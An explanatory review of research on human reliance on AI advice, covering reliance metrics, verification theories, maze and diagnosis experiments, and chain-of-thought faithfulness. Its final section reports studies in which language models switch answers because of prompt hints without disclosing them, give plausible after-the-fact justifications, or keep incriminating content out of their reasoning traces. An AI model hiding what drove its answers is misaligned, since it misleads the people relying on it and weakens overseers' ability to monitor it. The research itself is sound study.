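# Can people tell when an AI's reasoning is sound? Explanations, expert knowledge and reliance on AI advice

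## What is being judged, and how good judgement is measured

In AI-advised decision making, a computer system recommends an answer in a particular case and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor might read a model's suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer might read its forecast that a borrower will default. Many systems display an explanation with the answer, ranging from a few highlighted words to several pages of step-by-step reasoning. Researchers in computer science, psychology and medicine study whether people who see these explanations accept good advice and reject bad advice.

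Regulators tend to assume that people can check what they see. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration reissued *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its guidance on medical advice software. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists one criterion as being that such software should enable a health professional "to independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it. Under the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), the human overseers of high-risk systems should interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

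In an invented case, a man of 58 sees a doctor about a swollen, painful calf a few days after a long flight. The AI's answer is deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein of the leg, and it lists its reasons: hours of sitting still, swelling on one side only, and tenderness. The doctor decides whether to treat this as a clot. She may also have private knowledge, meaning relevant information that the AI lacks. For example, the patient may have mentioned a cyst behind that knee that nobody entered in the record.

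### Three questions about one piece of advice

A scan of the leg will show whether the answer is right. A specialist could tell whether the reasoning agrees with the knowledge of the field by reading it, without meeting the patient. Neither the scan nor the specialist can show whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer, because that depends on what happened inside the model. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how far an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer.

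Good advice would meet all of these standards, but advice can meet one and fail another. The grounds in the example are medically sound, but the answer may still be wrong, because a burst cyst behind the knee can produce the same signs. If the AI had written that the clot was in an artery, that step would be false, but the answer could still be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call these situations "plausible but wrong" and "right for the wrong reason". Both can mislead a reader who judges the answer by the quality of the reasoning. If the referral letter contained the words "possible clot" and the model only repeated them, the answer and grounds might both be correct, but the explanation would still misdescribe how the model reached the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a reasoning text can lay out a valid path to a solution without being the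 computation that the model performed.

Readers have direct access only to their impression of an explanation, not to any of these things. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, given what the reader knows, so the slip about the artery would look fine to many patients and absurd to a vascular surgeon. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a plausible explanation as one "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", but doesn't specify whose understanding, which is the central question for studies of expertise.

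Terminology varies somewhat across the literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers on hallucination, the production of false or unsupported text, use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the output and what the user supplied. A summary can be faithful to a document in this sense even if nobody knows how the model produced it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds another property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach some goal, such as a more accurate decision. Measuring utility requires an experiment with people because it can't be determined from the text alone.

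### Kinds of explanation

This literature needs a broad definition of an explanation: any material shown with an AI's answer to give a reason for it. The older experiments mostly used highlighted features. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, for example, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) coloured words in hotel reviews according to their computed influence on the AI's verdict that a review was genuine or fake. In images, a coloured patch covers the region that most influenced the answer. If an AI that looks for lung cancer marks a smudge outside the lung, the radiologist has reason to doubt its answer. Some systems show similar past cases instead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) compare this style with highlighting.

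It matters whether a written explanation comes before or after the answer. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that comes after the answer and plays no part in producing it. For example, a model labels a news claim false and, when asked why, writes that the official report gives a different date. Sun describes this as predicting first and explaining second, with the explanation conditioned on the answer already chosen. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its final answer. Given the equation 2x + 5 = 15, the trace might be "take 5 from both sides, so 2x is 10, so x is 5". OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range for trace length of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

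Users of many commercial products instead see a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic's newer models return no reasoning text unless the developer requests it. The documentation's sample summary, for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, is three lines of division with remainder and the result, 21. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it hosts and offers an optional summary. Anyone can download and run its open-weight gpt-oss models, and the operator can then display the trace itself. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how.

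A summary may misstate the trace, and the trace may misstate what determined the answer. Summarizing can also remove a false step, so that the argument looks sound and the reader can't catch the error. Results from experiments that show people full traces therefore don't automatically apply to products that show summaries, or vice versa.

### Trust, reliance and agreement

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI. Experimenters usually measure it with ratings. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is whether the person follows the advice. Trust and reliance often increase together, but someone may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is best, or trust an adviser in general and reject one odd suggestion. Higher trust ratings alone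 therefore don't establish that people followed the advice more often.

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people accept the AI's advice. Experimenters need to know whether the advice is right, so they either select cases that the AI got wrong or insert mistakes, called planted errors, into the advice or the reasoning and score whether people detect them. They then record the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Calibrated reliance, which many papers call "appropriate reliance", means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

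Counting acceptances can overstate reliance, because a doctor who would have diagnosed a clot anyway has not relied on the AI by agreeing with it. Casolin and colleagues point out that the usual scheme counts people as overreliant if they start with a wrong answer, receive the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it, although the AI may have changed nothing. For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues ask for a decision before the advice and another after it, and exclude every case in which the first decision already matched the advice.

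That leaves two kinds of case, each with its own ratio. When the person was at first wrong and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer. When the person was at first right and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer. If someone starts out wrong in 30 cases where the AI is right and switches to the right answer in 12, their relative AI reliance is 40%. If the same person starts out right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong and keeps their answer in 7, their relative self-reliance is 70%. A perfect score would be 100% on both, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical goal because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that anyone could recognise. If all of its errors were like that, the best policy would be to always follow whichever of the two, person or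 AI, is more accurate on average.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is slightly artificial, since many real users see the AI's answer before forming their own. For experiments that collected no first decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimates switching by comparison with a separate group that worked without advice. If 40% of the unadvised group disagree with the AI on a case and 30% of the advised group do, then a quarter of the possible switching took place. This gives a usable average but doesn't show whether any one person changed their mind.

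Grading by outcome has a deeper problem, which Fok and Weld illustrate with two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same forecast for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, accepting the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, even though no one could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, which treats accepting advice as appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would, given the information available. This standard is fairer to the person but harder to score, because someone has to work out how well each can be expected to do, and most experiments grade by outcome.

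Much of the field aims higher than good reliance. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It is a property of the pair's results, whereas reliance is a property of the person's behaviour. Fok and Weld imagine a task of sorting images into 1,000 classes, an AI that is right 10% of the time, and two people who can tell perfectly when it is. Both follow the AI exactly when they should and otherwise work alone. One of them is 80% accurate alone and ends at 82%; the other is 50% accurate alone and ends at 55%. Their reliance is equally good and their results are far apart, because rejecting a wrong answer is not the same as finding the right one. (For yes-or-no questions it is the same, and the arithmetic below assumes such questions.)

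### Discrimination and the readiness to accept

An explanation can change how much advice people accept without improving their choice of which advice to accept. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with problems like spotting a faint signal in noise, can measure the two separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI, and Berger and colleagues follow them in treating advice-taking as a detection task.

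The picture behind the mathematics is simple. Each piece of advice makes some impression of soundness, stronger or weaker. Right advice makes a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so right advice forms one bell curve along the scale and wrong advice forms another, and the two overlap. The person accepts whatever lands above some threshold. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, apart from any general readiness to accept, and its measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. It follows from the two acceptance rates:

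d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether the common rate is 10% or 90%. The threshold has a measure of its own, the response bias:

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right advice) + z(acceptance of wrong advice)]

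A negative c means the person leans towards accepting, a positive c towards rejecting. Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards acceptance improves the results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

In an invented example, a person accepts 80% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice before seeing an explanation. After seeing it, they accept 95% of correct advice and 90% of wrong advice.

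| | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 80% | 95% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 60% | 90% |
| Correct judgements if the AI is right 80% of the time | 72% | 78% |
| Correct judgements if the AI is right 50% of the time | 60% | 52.5% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Response bias, c | −0.55 | −1.46 |

An explanation might raise a person's acceptance of right advice from 80% to 95%, and of wrong advice from 60% to 90%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person's share of correct accept-or-reject judgements rises from 72% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%) to 78% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%), and an experimenter who looked only at this would report that the explanation works. If the AI is right half the time, the share falls from 60% to 52.5%, and the experimenter would report that the explanation does harm. Because the explanation adds 15 points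 of acceptance for right advice and 30 points for wrong advice, it improves the overall share only when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Experimenters often choose how much of the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but picked cases so that its advice was right in exactly half of them.

Discrimination fell either way, since d′ depends on the two acceptance rates and not on how often the AI is right. Greater willingness to accept advice does not by itself explain the fall. If the person had kept a d′ of 0.59 and only lowered the threshold until they accepted 95% of right advice, they would have accepted about 85% of wrong advice, rather than the actual 90%. (This calculation assumes bell curves of equal width; if the widths differ, a shift in the threshold can change d′ by itself.) A gain in accuracy alone therefore does not show better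 judgement, because people may only have agreed more with an AI that was mostly right. A rise in "appropriate reliance" is not conclusive either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a rise from explanations but warns against reading it as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

It also matters which cases the rates cover. Berger and colleagues take them only from cases where person and AI disagree, and assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. If p is the person's accuracy alone, q the AI's, and H and F are the rates at which the person accepts right and wrong advice in a disagreement, the accuracy of the final decisions is

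pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

where the terms stand for cases in which both were right, cases in which the person rightly held firm and cases in which the person rightly switched. Put in 70% for the person, 80% for the AI and the acceptance rates from the example. Accuracy now slips from 80.8% to 80.2%, although the AI is still right 80% of the time. The reason is that person and AI disagree in 38 cases out of 100 and the AI is right in only 24 of them, or 63%, just short of the two-thirds at which the explanation would pay. Both results still beat the AI alone, so the pair achieves complementary performance before and after, and discrimination has dropped all the same.

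The results in the table suggest both underreliance and overreliance. The AI is right 80% of the time and the person ends at 78%, so the person would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice, which suggests underreliance. But of the person's 22 errors in 100 cases, 18 come from accepting wrong advice and only 4 from rejecting right advice, which suggests overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds this contradiction in published studies and attributes it to a definition of reliance that mixes up how often a person follows the AI with how well the person chooses when to follow it.

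Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and always makes the best choice between them. They then calculate what this decision-maker would score if forced to side with the AI exactly as often as the person did. The drop from the ideal score to this constrained score is the reliance loss, and the further drop to the person's actual score is the discrimination loss. They express both as fractions of the possible gain, which is the difference between the ideal score and the better of the person's score alone and the AI's score alone. Suppose the ideal score is 90%, the constrained score 88%, the person's actual score 82% and the better score alone 80%. The reliance loss is then 2 points of a possible 10, and the discrimination loss is 6. Most of this person's loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, so a general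 appeal to trust it more or less would not address most of the problem.

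## Theories of when an explanation should help, and the early experiments behind them

Designers hoped that explanations would help people tell when to follow an AI's advice and when not to. A model that makes a mistake often has a bad reason for its answer, so a reader who sees the reason should be able to spot the mistake. For example, if a model classes a restaurant review as negative because of the word "terribly" in "terribly good", anyone who reads English can see what went wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe the hope that people will become sceptical when an explanation doesn't "make sense". This works only if wrong answers come with visibly worse explanations than right ones and readers look closely enough to notice.

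In early experiments, people helped by an AI that gave explanations did better than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed these studies and found that the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87%. The gains may therefore have come only from people agreeing more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were.

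Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, with an AI that was 84% accurate. Others answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with an AI that was 65% accurate. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either words that had influenced the model or phrases that one of the researchers had picked out. For the LSAT questions, it was a short written argument. Some groups saw an explanation for only the AI's preferred answer, some saw explanations for its top two answers, and some saw the second explanation only when the AI's confidence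 was low.

The pairs outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone in all three tasks, but in none of them did any style of explanation significantly improve on showing just the AI's answer and confidence, even when a human had chosen the phrases. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were mostly ones that people working alone would not have made, so participants saw it fail at easy cases and became wary.

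Two features of the design made it hard for explanations to show a benefit. The confidence figure already warned people about many of the doubtful cases, so an explanation had to add something to that warning. And for the LSAT, a researcher had composed a supporting argument for every wrong option, in the same tone and at the same length as the arguments for the right ones. Readers can hardly notice that an explanation makes no sense if someone has taken care that it does. (A fluent language model may produce much the same situation, which later experiments test directly.)

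Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data using their distinction between reliance loss and discrimination loss. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but they lost very little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because the main analysis assumed the ideal decision-maker already knew the experiment's data, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

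### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Fok and Weld theorize that explanations often fail because they help with a decision only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can trust the AI, ignore it, or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can easily check whether it crosses a wall, and needs to solve the maze only if it does. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is the less accurate of the two.

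Computer scientists call a large family of problems like this NP-complete. Finding a solution to one probably takes exponential time, but checking a proposed solution is quick. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid may take half an hour, while checking a full grid takes a minute or two.

An AI might instead explain its advice with a list of feature weights. For example, it forecasts that a defendant will be arrested again, and a bar chart shows that his age and previous arrests raised the predicted risk while his job lowered it. A judge can study every bar and still not know whether the forecast is right, because the bars describe how the model arrived at it. If they match her expectations, she feels that her view is confirmed. If they don't, Fok and Weld expect that she will often find it easier to explain the difference away.

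On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A maze route that the AI made up afterwards is just as useful as the one it actually searched, if it leads to the exit. A printout of every weight in a large model would be completely faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer. The same format can also work for one task and not for another. Readers can verify the answer to a factual question from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but they can't verify that a beer review is positive from one highlighted sentence, because the rest of the review may outweigh it.

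An explanation may also let people verify only part of an answer. A route through a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but another route may work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the best route to each. They also predict that drawing 90% of a route could be enough to help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* provides some evidence on this last prediction. In its experiments, 264 people looked for shortest paths through networks and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, and partial explanations reduced overreliance. However, the researchers left parts out to make people think, whereas Fok and Weld expected a partial route to help by saving work.

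To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. They credit explanations with complementary performance in only five, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. A stronger test would vary how much effort checking takes and see whether people's behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

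### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran that kind of test. They treat overreliance as a choice: people weigh the effort of engaging with a problem against what they gain by getting it right, and accept the AI's answer when engaging doesn't pay. In a simple version of this trade-off, checking is worthwhile if

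e × d × B > c

where e is the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a check exposes the error and leads to the right answer, B the value of being right, and c the cost of checking. If the AI errs one time in five and a check always works, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a right answer pays 50 cents, and a fifth of a cent when it pays one cent. A good explanation lowers c. It makes little difference if c was tiny to begin with, or if reading the explanation is as much work as solving the problem.

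Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route, as a highlighted line or as written directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

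| Comparison | Expected overreliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, easy and medium mazes | Higher in medium mazes | Confirmed |
| Easy mazes, with and without a highlighted route | The same | No difference found |
| Medium mazes, with and without a highlighted route | Lower with the route | Not confirmed |
| Hard mazes, with and without a highlighted route | Lower with the route | Confirmed in two studies |
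| Medium and hard mazes, highlighted route and written directions | Lower with highlighting | Confirmed |
| Hard mazes, bonus of $0.50 and of $0.01 per right answer | Lower with the larger bonus | Confirmed |
| Hard mazes, people who like difficult thinking and people who don't | Route affects them differently | Not confirmed |

Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted line but did no better than no explanation. An exploratory study made checking even easier by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

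The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with the AI's answer alone and earning less for solving one with an explanation. The lower offer moved up or down until they had no clear preference. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They gave up credits for highlighting in medium mazes even though it had not measurably reduced their overreliance there.

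The results for hard mazes, explanation format and bonuses are good evidence that overreliance depends on effort and rewards. The evidence from easy mazes is weaker. The estimated effect of the route there was close to zero, but its margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in hard mazes, so the study can't establish that explanations are useless when a task is easy. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) propose a rival account, in which people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. This is why some designers try to force reflection. The two accounts are partly compatible, since following a general rule also saves effort.

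Vasconcelos and colleagues use their theory to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. They suggest that judging reviews was perhaps too easy and that the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. That may be so, but nobody measured the effort involved at the time. The maze is also an unusually favourable case, because its explanations proved every right answer and had a visible flaw for every wrong one.

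### What people bring to an explanation

Even a maze requires the reader to know that routes can't cross walls, and most tasks require much more knowledge. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they used an AI's advice. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone worked through 16 cases alone and then saw the same cases with the AI's prediction, which was right in 10. The explanation was a set of feature weights in eight cases and a pair of similar past cases in the other eight, with the AI's prediction and the true outcome for each past case.

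Chen and colleagues describe three ways participants came to override the AI. Some already had a strong view of the answer. One participant, for example, ignored the AI because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn good money. Some used what they knew about the features, objecting for example that age should count for more than education. Others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable on the case at hand, most often that it had been wrong about both similar cases.

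| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The difference was largest when participants had been right at first and the AI was wrong, which is the situation that matters for overreliance. They ended with the right answer 13 of 31 times with feature weights and 24 of 38 times with similar cases. The recordings suggest this was because participants who saw coloured words tended to scan the colours instead of reading the biography, while those shown similar cases could read the biography first and form their own view. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less".

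The study was small and exploratory, and most participants had experience with machine learning. No participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the study can compare the two styles but can't show that either is better than plain advice. The warning sign was also unusually reliable, because when the AI was right about a case, it was never wrong about both similar cases. That might not hold in a larger set of cases.

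### The most that an explanation could add

Similar cases with their true outcomes teach people something about when the AI is right, and feature weights do not. A result in decision theory helps to show why this matters. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who sees the whole case and the AI's answer, and who knows how often each combination of the two goes with each true outcome. They prove that no explanation computed from the case and the answer can improve this person's expected result:

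R(case, answer, explanation) = R(case, answer)

Here R is the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. The explanation doesn't raise R, because it only restates information the ideal decision-maker already has. If the person can see everything the model used, the AI's answer doesn't raise R either.

Explanations can help real people because people overlook information, give it the wrong weight, and don't know how often the AI is right in cases like the present one. (The proof also wouldn't apply if the explanation revealed an input that the person couldn't see, such as a blood test from another hospital.) So a designer should ask which of these problems an explanation is meant to fix. In their earlier work, Guo and colleagues recommend telling people more about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, as well as how the AI reaches them. In their reanalysis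 of an experiment with fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's overall accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who saw a heatmap of influential words.

The same mathematics gives the most that any explanation could help someone to gain, which is the best average payoff with all the information about the case minus the best with none. Guo, Ustun and Hullman illustrate this with a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and 0.5 for no biopsy, so a biopsy makes sense when disease is more likely than not. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that perfect use of the case information would raise the average payoff by 0.12, or about a quarter, over the best fixed policy. Each of the four kinds of explanation they tried contained far less useful information by itself than the case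 did, so a doctor would still have to study the patient.

Before running an experiment, it makes sense to calculate how well a person would do by always picking the better of their own answer and the AI's. In the hotel review study, such a person would barely have beaten the AI alone. The human-AI pairs failed to beat the AI, but hardly any explanation could have changed that.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turn the idea into a design method. They estimate how much a piece of information could improve people's decisions, given the information those decisions already reflect. If people already take umbrellas whenever it is cloudy, pointing out the clouds would help little, but mentioning the temperature might help more. They then built an explanation that shows which features carry the information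 people have missed. In an experiment with crowd workers, showing it alongside ordinary feature weights reduced errors more than showing the weights alone. This is a problem for a strict reading of Fok and Weld's theory, because such an explanation can improve a decision without proving that the AI's answer is right.

### When there is no cheap check

Diagnosis is a hard case for these theories. The doctor seeing the man with the swollen calf can confirm in a minute that the leg is tender and that only one side is swollen. But this doesn't settle whether he has a clot, because an AI can give sound reasons for a wrong answer or false reasons for a right one. A scan would give her a much better answer, but the AI's explanation wouldn't make the scan any quicker or cheaper.

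In terms of the trade-off above, the stakes (B) are high, but the chance that reading the explanation will expose an error (d) is low. High stakes give a doctor a strong reason to check, but no better way of checking. Some of the uncertainty can't be removed, as with the two identical loan applications, but she can judge how likely a clot is and whether that justifies treatment or a scan. An explanation might still help her do this. If the patient has told her about a cyst and the AI's list of reasons doesn't mention it, she can see that the AI probably didn't take it into account, and adjust her estimate.

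*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a board-style game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations saved time, but they did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. This is roughly what the cost-benefit theory predicts if explanations speed up decisions without making mistakes easier to find.

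Estimating the price of a used car has the same difficulty but needs no medical training. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All of them received an AI's advice, and 102, chosen at random, also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to that advice. The researchers altered some of the model's input data so that its advice was wrong half the time, and participants never learned how they had done. The study counted harmful switches, in which someone gave up a right first judgement for the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches from a wrong first judgement to the AI's right one.

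People still made about one harmful switch each on average, compared with 0.6 helpful ones, but it is less clear that the explanations caused the harmful ones. The published correlations imply about 1.14 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group of this size. The figures for helpful switches are about 0.64 with explanations and 0.56 without. So there is no sign that the feature weights protected people from bad advice, and only a weak hint that they led to more harmful switches.

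Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. In their statistical model, explanations make the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduces harmful switches. But seeming more transparent also leads people to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and these two beliefs increase harmful switches. The experiment randomized only the explanations, though. Participants reported their beliefs in a questionnaire after the twelve cars, and some may have rated the AI as competent because they had just followed its advice.

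## Does the displayed reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Feature weights like those in the car-price study usually come from a calculation on the model. A reasoning trace, by contrast, is text that a language model generates like any other, one token at a time. Each token depends on the prompt and all the text so far, so the trace can influence the answer that follows it. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt, and sometimes the prompt alone determines it.

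In the case of the swollen calf, the words "possible clot" in the referral letter may make "deep vein thrombosis" nearly certain to be the model's answer before it has written anything. The model still lists the usual signs, because medical texts about clots do, and every sentence agrees with the textbook. A model that had weighed the signs could have written the same sentences, so even careful reading can't tell the doctor whether this one did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors, and this one leaves out the letter.

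Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish such after-the-fact justification from two other failures. A model may need the extra text to reach its answer even though the words don't describe the computation they support. Researchers test for this by damaging the displayed reasoning and checking whether the answers get worse. A model could also hide information in its choice or order of words. Researchers test for that by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. The usual test for after-the-fact justification is to add a hint to the prompt.

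### Adding a hint to the prompt

The experimenter asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this approach, for example by putting a suggested answer in the prompt or arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always in the same position. These features systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025) then tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful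 traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a trace's length is not a sign that it is faithful.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 runs the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

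| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are for hints that apply social pressure. Ordinary users often give such hints, for instance by writing "I think it's a clot, do you agree?"

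These percentages vary with the test and with how the traces are classified. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% under one method of classifying the traces and 98.9% under another. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have been due to chance.

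In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told eleven frontier models to end each response with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on. To avoid counting answers that matched the user's suggestion by chance, they asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential only if the suggested answer came up at most once in those four attempts. Nine of the models named an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% and GPT-5 mini in 71%, but they also named suggestions that had made no difference, in 23% and 65% of cases. The average of the share of influential suggestions a model named and the share of other suggestions it correctly left out was 66% for GPT-5.5 and 53% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

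Zhou and colleagues measured what the final response discloses, which is a stricter test than checking the trace but closer to what many users see. Young's rough keyword count suggests that the difference is large, with about 87.5% of traces referring to the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Zhou and colleagues also trained four open models to report what their answers had depended on, which raised the models' average scores to 85–90%.

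The medical results are similar. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 86–92% of them correctly without help. When a hint named a wrong option, the models chose that option 74–85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the wrong-hint cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. It may be reasonable for a model to take a hint like "The correct answer is option B" seriously, but someone reading an explanation that leaves out the hint would think the model chose its answer for medical reasons.

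Developers' reports on 2026 models are incomplete. Davies and Bearman found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, although less of it in more powerful models. The trend at OpenAI seems to be the opposite. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace.

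### Unfaithful reasoning without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models without using hints, which might be considered artificial. They asked 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether an Indian river lies south of an Argentine salt flat and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly about hemispheres. It also wrongly answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts, and one trace contained the argument that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it.

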